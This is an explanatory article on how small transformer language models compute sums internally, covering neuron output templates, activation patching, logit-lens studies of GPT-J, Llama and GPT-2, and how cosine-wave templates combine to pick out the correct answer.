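# How Small Language Models Add Small Numbers

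## How a language model produces the answer to a sum

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that might come next. Nearly all current ones are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017, and many of them can complete "7 + 6 =" with "13" without writing out any working. They learn to do this during training, which adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the model predicts text well. Nobody programs in the rules of addition, and the procedure the model learns is not obvious from its weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover such procedures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Addition is a convenient test case because the right answer is always known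 and a researcher can try every pair of operands (the two numbers to add, a and b).

Most of the detailed evidence concerns small language models, from one-layer toy transformers to pretrained models of about 8 billion parameters. Broadly, it suggests that neurons, which are units in the transformer's MLP layers, each raise the scores of some candidate answers and lower the scores of others. On this account, no single neuron has to pick out the correct sum. It gets the highest score because the neurons' effects on its score reinforce one another, while their effects on the other candidates' scores offset one another.

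### From "7 + 6 =" to "13"

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, the items of a fixed vocabulary. In many models, "7 + 6 =" becomes four tokens: 7, +, 6 and =. The model then looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model used in much of this research, each embedding is a list of 4,096 numbers. At each token position, the embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector to which every layer adds its output. Because layers can only add to the stream, a layer can remove an earlier vector only by adding one that cancels it.

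Each layer has two parts. One of them, attention, moves information between positions. At each position, it computes weights for that position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mixture of information from them. Because no position receives information from later ones, the position of "7" never receives anything about the 6. The position of "=" is last, so it can receive information from all the others, and the model predicts the next token from the vector at that position.

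The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward layer) works on one position at a time. In its plain form, leaving out constant terms, it computes

MLP(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x) = Σᵢ σ(wᵢ · x) vᵢ

where x is the vector from the residual stream, wᵢ is the i-th row of the matrix W₁, vᵢ is the i-th column of the matrix W₂, and σ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. One MLP neuron is one term of the sum on the right. Its activation, σ(wᵢ · x), is a single number that varies with the prompt, while its output vector vᵢ stays the same once training is over. So a neuron that is active on "7 + 6 =" adds vᵢ to the stream at the "=" position, and on "7 + 5 =" it adds the same vector in a larger or smaller amount. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, write the MLPs of Llama-3-8B as the same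 kind of sum. That model has a gated layer, where two products with x jointly set the activation, but the output is still a weighted sum of fixed vectors.

After the last layer the model compares the final vector h at "=" with a stored vector uₜ for every token t in the vocabulary. The product zₜ = uₜ · h is the token's logit, its score, and the table of vectors uₜ is the unembedding. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

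P(t) = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ)

Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. If the logit for 13 is 2 higher than the logit for 12, then 13 is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable, and adding 5 to every logit changes nothing. Because h is the sum of everything the layers added, each logit is also a sum of contributions (up to a final rescaling of h), including one from each neuron. A neuron's output template is the pattern of increases and decreases that its output vector produces in the logits of the number tokens.

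### Whole numbers or digits

This explanation assumes that "13" is a single token, which depends on the model. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) notes that Llama 3 has a token for every number of one, two or three digits, and *IGC* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B splits longer numbers into groups of three digits from the left. Gemma and Qwen split every number into single digits. Mistral and Phi do too, but they also put a separate space token in front, so "10" becomes three tokens, according to the counts in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026).

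For a one-token answer, the model has to determine the whole number in a single forward pass (one run through all the layers), and a single list of logits includes 13 and all the competing answers. A digit-wise model only has to produce "1" in its first pass after "=", and that digit would be correct for any sum from 10 to 19. It produces the "3" in the next pass, when the "1" is already part of the text.

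Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained four-layer transformers from scratch on three-digit addition, with the units digit first, and varied the tokenisation of the operands and of the result independently. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to recover each digit of the sum from the activations at the "=" position. In models that output the sum digit by digit, the probes recovered only the units digit, which is output first; tens and hundreds stayed near chance at every layer. In models that output whole numbers, the probes could recover all three digits by the last layer. The tokenisation of the operands made little difference to these probe results. Accuracy on the sums did vary with operand tokenisation, which fits less neatly with the paper's thesis that the output side drives performance. Among the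 best checkpoints, models with whole-number output solved 85.3% of sums with whole-number operands and 98.9% with operands split into digits.

Pretrained models show a similar probe result. For three-digit results, *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports high probe accuracy for every digit in Llama-3, whereas in Gemma and Mistral, accuracy for the last digit stays below 0.24 in all layers when the models produce the first. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) accordingly treats Gemma 2 9B as having learned a different task from models with multi-digit tokens. Researchers who want to find a whole sum represented in one place therefore choose models with whole-number tokens, and their findings may not hold for Gemma or Qwen.

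### Methods for tracing an answer

Much of the evidence comes from interfering with the model's computation. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on "2 + 9 =" and saves the output of one component. The researcher then runs the model on "7 + 6 =", replacing that component's output with the saved one. If 13 becomes less likely and 11 more likely, the component carries information that the answer depends on.

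Ablation replaces a component's activation with zero, or with its average over many sums. If the model then fails on "7 + 6 =", the model depended on something specific that the component supplied. If it still gives 13, the component may be irrelevant, or another part may be able to do the same job.

Faithfulness measures how much of the full model's behaviour a chosen part reproduces alone. To test this on "7 + 6 =", the researcher leaves that part intact, ablates the rest, and checks how this affects the answer, 13. Nikankin and colleagues compare the logit of 13 with the highest logit, on a scale where the full model scores 1 and a completely ablated one scores 0. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) instead count how many of the sums that the full model gets right the reduced model also gets right. A score of 0.96 on the first scale does not mean that the reduced model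 gets 96% of these sums right.

Researchers can also measure a component's direct effect on the logits without intervening on the model. Multiplying the component's output on "7 + 6 =" by the unembedding vectors of 12, 13 and 14 gives how much it adds to each of their scores. (The same operation on the residual stream is called the logit lens.) This method misses the component's effects through later layers, and it can also overstate the component's importance. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes an arithmetic circuit in which the layer-31 MLP has the strongest answer signal of any single MLP, with the correct answer among its top five tokens 57% of the time, even though the circuit does not need that MLP.

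### Attention carries the operands, later MLPs produce the sum

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) reported an early result on which part of the model does what in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*. They used activation patching, which they called causal mediation analysis. They mainly studied GPT-J, and also checked Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and Goat, a version of LLaMA trained further on arithmetic. For each of the four operations, they used six question templates, such as "How much is 7 plus 6?", and drew 50 pairs of prompts per template for GPT-J. Numbers ran from 1 to 300, because larger ones do not reliably fit into one token. The first LLaMA splits numbers into digits, so for LLaMA and Goat they used only sums and other problems with single-digit results.

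Their measure of a component's importance, the indirect effect, averages two relative changes. With P for probabilities before the patch and Q for probabilities after it, patching from "2 + 9 =" into "7 + 6 =" gives

IE = ½ [ (Q(11) − P(11)) / P(11) + (P(13) − Q(13)) / Q(13) ]

In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the effect was concentrated in a few places. The first-layer MLP mattered at the two operand tokens, as expected, since those are the tokens that differ. At the last position, attention mattered in layers 11 to 18, and MLPs mattered most around layers 19 and 20.

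On that evidence alone, the late MLPs could carry either the operands or the answer. Stolfo and colleagues tested this with a second set of prompt pairs that have different operands but the same answer, such as "7 + 6" and "5 + 8". Patching a component that carries operands between such prompts should still have an effect, while patching one that carries only the answer should have almost none. Attention kept much the same profile, but the effect of the MLPs around layer 20 fell sharply. The table gives the share of the total MLP effect, across all positions, that comes from MLPs in the second half of the network at the last position. Totals are sums of log(IE + 1) over components.

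| Model | Answers differ | Answers the same |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 40.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-J, numbers as words | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| Goat | 33.5% | 7.4% |
| LLaMA 7B | 36.1% | 7.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 43.2% | 5.8% |

Because these figures are shares, shrinking all effects equally would not lower them, so the drop points to the late MLPs in particular. Those MLPs also don't matter equally for every question whose answer is a number. Their share was 8.7% when GPT-J only had to repeat a number from the prompt ("Paul has…"), and 4.2% for factual questions such as capitals.

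The design treats each attention module and each MLP as a block, so it locates the result without explaining how the block computes it. The one finer-grained test, at layer 19, used "neuron" to mean a dimension of the MLP's output vector, not the hidden unit of the equation above. GPT-J answered only 69.3% of the addition questions correctly, even with two solved examples in each prompt. Nikankin and colleagues dropped the solved examples, kept only prompts that the model completes correctly, and found the same overall flow in Llama-3-8B, with similar results in Llama-3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Very few attention heads (the parallel units of an attention module) mattered, and each of these copies information from a single operand or operator position to the last position. In Llama-3-8B, linear probes could recover the answer accurately only at the last position, from layer 16 on.

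In principle, the model could have worked out the sum at the position of "6", which has access to the 7 and the plus sign, and attention could then have passed the finished 13 to "=". Mamidanna and colleagues tested how much the model needs such earlier work. In Llama-3-8B, they replaced the vector at each position, after the first 15 of 32 layers, with its average over prompts that share the token at that position. This removes any information the vector holds about the other numbers. They then let the last position read from the others in the next two layers (15 and 16, counting from zero) and in none after that. On sums of three numbers, the modified model kept a faithfulness of 0.995.

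The figure was 0.854 on plain two-number sums, and 0.771 in Llama-3.1-8B. It fell to 0.620 in Pythia-6.9B and 0.647 in GPT-J, even with seven or eight layers for the transfer, so the sharp transfer is partly a feature of the Llama models. It also depends on the sum being written as bare arithmetic. When the sum was presented as a story about John's and Jane's cookies, the full Llama-3-8B was right 99.8% of the time and the stripped-down version was almost never right.

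In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) also tested the transfer of operands, using a model above the small range. They compared GPT-NeoX-20B, which solved 97% of their additions with numbers up to 99, with GPT-2 XL, which solved 8%. Both models represent each integer from 0 to 520 as a single token. In GPT-NeoX-20B, they swapped one layer's attention output at the last position between prompts that differ in one operand or in the operator, such as "78 + 62" and "78 + 93". These swaps, which they call interchange interventions, are a form of activation patching. The results suggested that attention in layers 12 to 19 carries the operand information to the last position. With the logit lens, the answer appeared later, from about layer 26 of 44 for small sums and around layers 35 to 40 for large ones.

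In 64% of cases, only one of the two operands ever appeared as the top token after an attention module. Baeumel and colleagues speculate that the model treats this operand as the argument of a function that transforms the other. But the logit lens detects only what the stream holds in the format of output tokens, so it would miss an operand in another format, and they themselves suppose that the missing operand is present in a more implicit form. In GPT-2 XL they found no clear difference between what attention adds and what MLPs add. They take the division of labour between the two to be crucial for arithmetic, though comparing two models that differ in size and training cannot establish that. They also acknowledge that their experiments do not confirm that the later MLPs rely on the operands that attention supplies.

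*Assign and Add* (2026) provides some evidence on that last point from a toy model, a small transformer that does modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face). In the second layer, the "=" position attends strongly to the two operands, and probes before and after that layer's MLP indicate that the MLP is critical for computing the sum. In pretrained models, only a minority of each MLP's neurons seem to do the arithmetic. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) finds the neurons with a causal role in arithmetic mainly in the middle and later layers, and in Llama-3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, to reach high faithfulness.

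## What a neuron's output template is

Multiplying a neuron's output vector by the unembedding vectors of the number tokens gives its output template. For neuron n with output vector vₙ, and a number token y with unembedding vector u_y,

tₙ(y) = vₙ · u_y

If the neuron's activation on a prompt is mₙ, it contributes mₙ tₙ(y) to the logit of y.

As a toy example in two dimensions, suppose vₙ = (2, −1) and the unembedding vectors of 12, 13 and 14 are (1, 1), (2, 0) and (1, 3). The template is then 1 for 12, 4 for 13 and −1 for 14. With an activation of 0.5, the neuron adds 0.5, 2 and −0.5 to the three logits. The logit of 13 rises by 1.5 more than that of 12, so the probability of 13 relative to 12 is multiplied by e^1.5 ≈ 4.5. A different prompt can change the activation, but this only scales the three additions by the same factor. With an activation of 0.1, for example, they are 0.1, 0.4 and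 −0.1.

Only differences between logits matter, so a template of 11, 14 and 9 would favour 13 over its neighbours as much as one of 1, 4 and −1. But the first template would raise all three numbers more relative to words, which affects whether the model answers with a number. To compare the shapes of templates, a researcher can subtract each template's average over the number tokens.

### Limits of the formula

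The model rescales the final vector h before it applies the unembedding. In Llama models this step, RMSNorm, divides h by its root-mean-square size, rms(h), and multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. With g for the list of those constants and ⊙ for coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, the neuron's direct contribution to the logit of y is really

(mₙ / rms(h)) × vₙ · (g ⊙ u_y)

The divisor differs from prompt to prompt but is the same for every token, so it scales the whole template equally. The constants in g do change the template's shape, but they stay fixed after training, so we can multiply them into the unembedding vectors once and then use the simple formula. GPT-2 and GPT-J also subtract the mean of h's coordinates, which is equivalent to subtracting the mean of vₙ's coordinates from vₙ. Ablating a neuron changes rms(h), which rescales every other contribution.

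The formula also leaves out any effect a neuron has through later layers. Neurons in the last layer have no such indirect effect, but for neurons in the middle of the network it can be most of the total. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that in GPT-J, MLPs 14 to 18 mainly feed later layers, while MLPs 19 to 27 write to the logits. A neuron in layer 15 could therefore matter a good deal for addition and still have a template with no recognisable pattern.

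Some evidence suggests that the detour usually preserves what a neuron adds. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. But they interpreted the output vectors with a method called the J-lens, so the result may not hold for the plain product vₙ · u_y.

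A negative activation reverses the template, so the neuron lowers the numbers with positive entries and raises those with negative ones. This cannot happen with ReLU, but GPT-2 uses a smoother function, GELU, whose output can dip to about −0.17. In gated models such as Llama, the activation is a product of two quantities and can be strongly negative. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" when the prompt asks about the author of the fourth Gospel or about the password cracker John the Ripper. When this neuron's gate is open, its activation is always negative, so it adds the negative of its output vector. Someone who looked only at the vector would wrongly conclude that the neuron suppresses "John".

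### Possible shapes

The rows below show four simple templates over ten of the number tokens. The values are invented, and real templates are noisier.

| Template | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number (13) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A range (12 to 14) | −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Last digit 3 | −1 | −1 | 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
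| Even numbers | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

On "7 + 6 =", a neuron with the last-digit template and an activation of 0.5 would raise the logit of 13 by 2.5 relative to that of 12, which multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 12. It would not separate 13 from 23. The range template separates 13 from 23 but not from 12 or 14. The even-number template lowers the logit of 13, so a neuron with that template would make the correct answer less likely if it fired here. The next section explains how a model combines many such partial effects to arrive at a single number.

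Some template shapes are harder for a network to produce than others. A neuron's template is higher at 13 than at 14 by vₙ · (u₁₃ − u₁₄), so if the two unembedding vectors are nearly identical, only a very long output vector can separate the two numbers. Sharp single-number templates therefore need longer output vectors than broad ones, and the unembedding table largely determines which broad templates a short vector can produce.

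One such table is Distil-GPT2's. The model is a compressed six-layer version of GPT-2, and it represents each integer from 0 to 361, with its preceding space, as a single token. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Counting in Distil-GPT2* (Teplica, 2023) used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the embeddings of these integers vary most. Each of the first ten directions combined a pattern that repeats every ten numbers with much slower variation. Much of the repeating part was spikes at multiples of 10, but one direction mostly alternated between even and odd numbers.

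Distil-GPT2 uses the same table for embedding and unembedding, so a neuron whose output vector lies along the alternating direction has an even-number template or the reverse. Output vectors along most of the other directions give templates that repeat every ten numbers on top of a slow trend. Teplica did not calculate any neuron's template, so this only indicates which template shapes a neuron could easily have.

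### Templates, firing patterns and stored facts

A template describes what a neuron adds, and has no information about when it does so. That depends on the neuron's input vector wₙ, through its firing pattern, which is its activation as a function of the operands. On the prompt "a + b =" the neuron's direct contribution to the logit of y, leaving out the normalisation, is

mₙ(a, b) × tₙ(y)

The two factors come from different weights and need not resemble each other. A neuron could fire when both operands are odd and raise all the even numbers, which would be useful because two odd numbers always have an even sum. Another could fire on the same prompts and lower the even numbers. Both are possible in this architecture, and only training makes the useful combination more likely. The "John" neuron adds "John", but an automated description of when it activates does not mention John.

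This separation is central to an influential description of MLP layers. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2021) proposes that an MLP layer works like a table of stored entries. Each input vector wₙ is a key, and each output vector vₙ is the value stored with it. The layer scales each value by how strongly the incoming vector x matches its key, then adds the scaled values together. Its output can therefore combine many entries, whereas an ordinary lookup table returns only the one whose key matches.

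Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model of Wikipedia text. For a sample of keys, they collected the pieces of text that activated each key most, and human annotators found recurring patterns in them. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly shared wording, while in the upper layers they were more often shared topics. Geva and colleagues also multiplied the value vectors by the output embeddings, which applies the template formula to the whole vocabulary. In the upper layers, a value's top token matched the word that followed its key's strongest example far more often than chance, though most still did not match. They noted that this multiplication naively assumes that all layers use the same coordinates, which is the difficulty with later layers described above.

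The word "memory" can suggest that each neuron stores a fact, which would be a much stronger claim for addition. A neuron would store "7 + 6 = 13" if and only if it fired on just that sum (and perhaps on 6 + 7) and its template had a single peak at 13. If a neuron raises only 13 but fires on every pair that adds up to 13, it responds to something those pairs have in common, and we still need to explain how the network detected it. If a neuron fires only on 7 + 6 but raises every number from 10 to 19, it narrows down the answer without determining it.

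Even ordinary facts don't seem to depend on a single neuron. Shone and Dunlap report that one usually has to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

### Years in GPT-2 small

Researchers have studied neurons and templates for numbers in pretrained models far smaller than GPT-J or Llama-3-8B, using the tasks of choosing a plausible year and counting upwards. Neither task is addition, so the results help explain what neurons can contribute to a number's score but not how a model combines two operands.

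In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, prompts of the form "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The next token is the last two digits of the end year, and any number above 11 makes sense. They calculated how much individual MLP neurons contribute to the logit of each possible end year, for each possible start year. They found that specific neurons together lower the logits of years before the start year and raise the logits of years after it.

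Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reproduces the grids for three of these neurons, with start years down the side and end years across the top. Each row of a neuron's grid is its activation for that start year multiplied by the same template, so every row changes from negative to positive at the same end year. The paper describes each neuron as lowering the years before the start year and raising the later ones, but no single neuron can literally do this for all start years.

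A neuron whose template is negative up to 40 and positive above 40 is exactly right for a war that began in 1740. If the war began in 1711, the same neuron lowers the acceptable end years 12 to 40, and if it began in 1770, the neuron raises the unacceptable end years 41 to 69. The neuron can fire more or less strongly for different start years, and because GPT-2 uses GELU, it can even reverse its template slightly, but it cannot move the boundary. A comparison that works for every start year therefore needs several neurons with different boundaries, active to different degrees. One would expect this to produce the vertical bands that Goodfire notes in the grids.

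Goodfire, an interpretability company, repeated the analysis with learned features in place of neurons. It trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs using a very large set of units, called features, with few active at once. The transcoder had 49,152 features per layer, 589,824 in total, and was trained on 100 million tokens of web text. It is an approximation, with a reported token accuracy of 59%.

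A feature adds one vector to its own layer and another to each later layer. Goodfire summed these vectors and multiplied the total by the unembedding vectors, which gives the feature's equivalent of a neuron's template. It chose features using the single prompt about a war that began in 1711. For each of the ten end years with the highest logits, it took the 16 most influential features, a total of 160 before it removed duplicates. It then ran about 100 prompts, one for each start year, to see how these features behaved. The table gives most of the features that Goodfire picked by hand as clear or interesting.

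| Feature | Active for start years | Raises end years | Lowers end years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 425104 | almost all | above 12, most strongly above 60 | up to 12 |
| 461858 | 6 to 14 | about 10 to 30 | above 30 |
| 349410 | 11 only | around 11 | none reported |
| 402486 | under 27 | in the same low range | larger ones |
| 399423 | odd | even | odd |
| 456115 | not reported | ending in 0 or 5 | ending in 1, 4, 6 or 9 |
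| 475549 | some that end in 1 | ending in 2 | not reported |

Most of the shapes from the earlier illustration appear here (ranges, even numbers and a fixed last digit), along with a preference for multiples of 5. The last four rows have little to do with choosing a later year, but feature 399423 ranked sixth of 146 in its influence on the logit of 20, and feature 402486 ranked fourteenth of 137. Goodfire treats feature 402486 as working against the task because it favours small years over large ones. This is less clear for the prompt used to select it, because 12 to 26 are acceptable end years for a war that began in 1711.

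Goodfire was puzzled that feature 425104 hardly depends on the start year, so that it can raise 62 even when the war began in 1790. This follows from the formula, because a feature's contribution, like a neuron's, is one activation times a fixed vector. These features use ReLU, so their activations are never negative. The start year can therefore make a feature strong, weak or off, but it can't change the end years at which the feature switches from lowering to raising. If features like these do produce a proper comparison, different features must be active for different start years, as 461858 is for 6 to 14. Goodfire supposes that many similar features exist for other start years, but it selected features with only one prompt, so it did not check.

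A feature's firing pattern can also depend heavily on which texts a researcher tries. In the year prompts, feature 349410 is active only for 11, so it looks like an entry for a special case. In ordinary text, it is active before many different numbers under 30, in timestamps, forum posts and technical specifications. The even-number feature 399423 is most active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, as in "pros and cons". Goodfire takes it to represent opposition in general, with odd and even as one instance. Goodfire based this interpretation on inspecting the grid and the strongest examples, and did not test whether switching the feature off made even years less likely.

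### Counting in Distil-GPT2

Teplica's main experiment used runs of 30 consecutive numbers separated by spaces, such as 147, 148, 149. Distil-GPT2 predicted the next number with an accuracy of 0.998. It cannot do this through its embeddings alone, because a model that uses the same embedding table for input and output, with nothing in between, will generally repeat the last token. So the attention modules and MLPs have to turn 150 into 151.

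To find the parts that matter, Teplica replaced the outputs of selected attention heads with their outputs from a different run of consecutive numbers. Accuracy was still 0.86 with all the MLPs but only six heads left intact. Teplica then ablated MLP neurons one at a time and examined the most important ones, about 0.5% of the total. For this task, a firing pattern has one axis, the current number, instead of the two needed for addition.

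The last digit explained most of the behaviour of about a third of these neurons. Neuron 413 in layer 1, for example, was much more active on numbers ending in 1 than on others. The activity of another third varied slowly with the size of the number, often irregularly. One of them was active mostly below 30 and between 90 and 140. Some neurons that looked irregular combined two repeating patterns, with periods of 10 and about 26 in one case. Others repeated every 2, 2.5 or 5 numbers. A neuron in layer 4 with a period of 5 was among the most important in the model. Ablating it alone lowered the probability of the correct token by several percentage points.

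These are all firing patterns, and the ablations show that the neurons matter for counting, but not which numbers they raise. The natural guess is that a neuron that fires on numbers ending in 1 has a template that raises numbers ending in 2. Goodfire's feature 475549 has that combination, but it is a learned feature rather than a neuron, and it comes from a different model, GPT-2 small. Neurons 1003 and 2599 in layer 5 of Distil-GPT2 would be good candidates for a direct check. Their firing patterns repeat roughly every ten numbers, with peaks at last digits 3 or 4, and layer 5 is the model's last, so no later layer can alter what they add. The two neurons could have quite different templates, even though their firing patterns are similar enough to suggest that they do the same job.

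Counting is closer to addition than the year task is, since going from 150 to 151 is adding one. But the one never appears in the prompt and never changes, so a neuron that responds to the last digit of the current number has enough information to favour the last digit of the next number. In "7 + 6 =", the last digit of the answer depends on both operands, so a neuron that responds to only one of them cannot determine it.

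## How templates reinforce and cancel each other

On the prompt "a + b =", the logit of a candidate answer y is a sum:

z_y(a, b) = r_y(a, b) + Σₙ mₙ(a, b) tₙ(y)

The sum runs over all the MLP neurons at the "=" position. As before, mₙ(a, b) is the activation of neuron n, and tₙ(y) is the entry for y in its output template. The term r_y(a, b) covers what the embedding and the attention modules add directly. The formula again leaves out the final rescaling. There is no separate term for a neuron's effects through later layers because the later activations and attention outputs already include them.

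The model's top answer to "7 + 6 =" is 13 if z₁₃ − z_y is positive for every other candidate y. Each neuron adds mₙ (tₙ(13) − tₙ(y)) to that difference. A neuron that raises all the odd numbers equally raises 13 relative to 12 and 14 but not relative to 11, though other neurons can separate 13 from 11. No single neuron has to identify the correct sum, as long as the neurons together raise 13 more than every wrong candidate.

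In terms researchers borrow from wave physics, templates interfere constructively at a number that most of them raise, and destructively at a number that some raise and others lower. The model gets its answer through this template interference, whereas superposition interference is unwanted crosstalk in a network that stores more features than it has dimensions.

### An invented example with three neurons

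The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from any model. Suppose the candidates are 0 to 18, all the possible sums of two one-digit numbers, and three neurons fire on "7 + 6 =" with an activation of 1:

- The parity neuron adds 1 to odd numbers and −1 to even ones.
- The remainder neuron adds 2 to numbers that leave a remainder of 3 after division by 5, and −0.5 to the rest.
- The range neuron adds 1 to the numbers from 10 to 15 and −1 to the rest.

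| Candidates | Parity | Remainder | Range | Total | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 69.8% |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 9.4% |
| 11, 15 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 5.7% |
| 8, 18 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1.3% |
| 10, 12, 14 | −1 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.8% |
| 1, 5, 7, 9, 17 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.8% |
| 0, 2, 4, 6, 16 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | −2.5 | 0.1% |

The parity neuron raises the scores of nine candidates, the remainder neuron those of four, and the range neuron those of six. Only 13 is in all three groups. Doubling all the activations keeps the candidates in the same order but doubles the gaps between their scores, which raises the probability of 13 to about 97%.

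Ablating the neurons in turn has quite different effects:

| Change | Highest-scoring candidates | Probability of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 70% |
| Parity neuron removed | 13 | 52% |
| Range neuron halved | 13 | 54% |
| Range neuron removed | 3 and 13 | 34% |
| Remainder neuron removed | 11, 13 and 15 | 23% |

Without the parity neuron, 13 is still the top answer, because it is the only number from 10 to 15 with a remainder of 3. The neuron does raise the probability of 13 by lowering the even candidates. A researcher who ablated it would miss this effect by counting correct answers but see it by measuring probabilities. Weakening the range neuron has a gradual effect. At half strength, the probability of 13 falls from 70% to 54%, but 13 is still the clear top answer. With the neuron removed, the probability falls to 34% and the model no longer has a clear top answer.

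Without the range neuron, two numbers that differ by 10 are tied. Numbers with the same parity and the same remainder after division by 5 always have the same last digit, so the parity and remainder neurons together determine the last digit but cannot distinguish 3 from 13. If a neuron for the range 0 to 5 fired by mistake in place of the range neuron, the model would answer 3 instead of 13.

Real templates are less regular, but a model has far more than three of them. Suppose that each of 100 neurons adds 0.1 to the logit of 13, and adds either 0.1 or −0.1 at random to the logit of each other candidate. Any one neuron raises about half the wrong candidates as much as it raises 13. But over all 100 neurons, the total for 13 is 10, while the total for a wrong candidate averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Adding more neurons widens the gap, because the total for 13 grows in proportion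 to the number of neurons, while the standard deviation for wrong candidates grows only with its square root.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealised networks with one hidden layer, whose weights follow cosine or square waves, almost surely reach perfect accuracy on modular addition as the number of neurons goes to infinity. But trained neurons aren't independent. If many of them have templates that repeat every ten numbers, their contributions also add up at 3 and 23, and adding more neurons of the same kind would not help.

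### Templates as waves

Many of these patterns have a simple description in terms of cosine waves. The parity template is a wave with a period of 2 and its peaks at the odd numbers. The remainder template is exactly the sum of two waves, with periods of 5 and 2.5:

cos(2π(y − 3)/5) + cos(2π(y − 3)/2.5)

This equals 2 at 3, 8, 13 and 18, and −0.5 at every other whole number from 0 to 18. A template that picks out numbers with a particular remainder when divided by 5 therefore contributes a wave with a period of 2.5, although no ordinary property of numbers repeats every 2.5.

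Writing s for the correct sum a + b, one can build a whole list of logits from such waves:

L(y) = Σ_T A_T cos(2π(y − s)/T)

where T runs over a few periods and each A_T is a positive weight. At y = s every cosine equals 1, its highest possible value, so the waves reinforce one another there. At other numbers some of the waves are lower, and they partly cancel.

The peak of L(y) has to move when the sum changes, even though each neuron's template is fixed. A trigonometric identity explains how this is possible:

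cos(2π(y − s)/T) = cos(2πs/T) cos(2πy/T) + sin(2πs/T) sin(2πy/T)

On the right, cos(2πy/T) and sin(2πy/T) are two fixed templates, and the factors in front of them are activations that depend on the sum. For a period of 10, the activations are about −0.31 and 0.95 when the sum is 13, and −0.81 and 0.59 when it is 14. This change in activations moves the peak from 13 to 14. ReLU neurons can't have negative activations, so they need more than two templates, with peaks at different numbers. Any combination of waves with the same period is a wave with that period, so the group can still place its peak at the sum.

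The next table shows how waves with different periods divide the work when the correct sum is 13 and all the weights are 1.

| Period | 13 | 12, 14 | 11, 15 | 8, 18 | 3, 23 | 63 | 113 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.81 | −1 | 1 |
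| Total | 5 | 0.31 | 1.80 | 0.95 | 4.81 | 3 | 5 |

Waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 separate 13 from its neighbours by a wide margin, but each has the same value at 3, 13 and 23, so they determine only the last digit of the answer. The wave with a period of 100 is nearly flat between 12 and 14, and at equal weights it gives 13 a lead of only 0.19 over 23. With 20 times the weight, the lead is 3.8.

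The long wave does not have to peak in exactly the right place. If it peaks at 16 instead of 13, it gives 14 a slightly higher score than 13, but the short waves easily outweigh this difference. It still gives 13 a higher score than 23 as long as its peak is below 18. Once the peak moves past 18, 23 scores higher than 13, and the model's answer is off by exactly 10.

All five periods in the table divide 100 evenly, so they give 13 and 113 the same score. Separating them takes a longer period or a part that does not repeat. One possible non-repeating part is −k(y − s)², which is highest when the candidate y equals the correct sum s. It expands to 2ksy − ky² − ks², and the last term is the same for every candidate. That leaves a straight-line template, y, with an activation proportional to the sum, and a fixed curve, −ky², that lowers the scores of large numbers. If the correct sum is 13 and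 k = 0.02, 14 scores 0.02 below 13, while 23 scores 2 below and 113 scores 200 below. The helix that *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* fits to numbers inside pretrained models also combines a straight line with several periods.

### The cosine sum in a toy transformer

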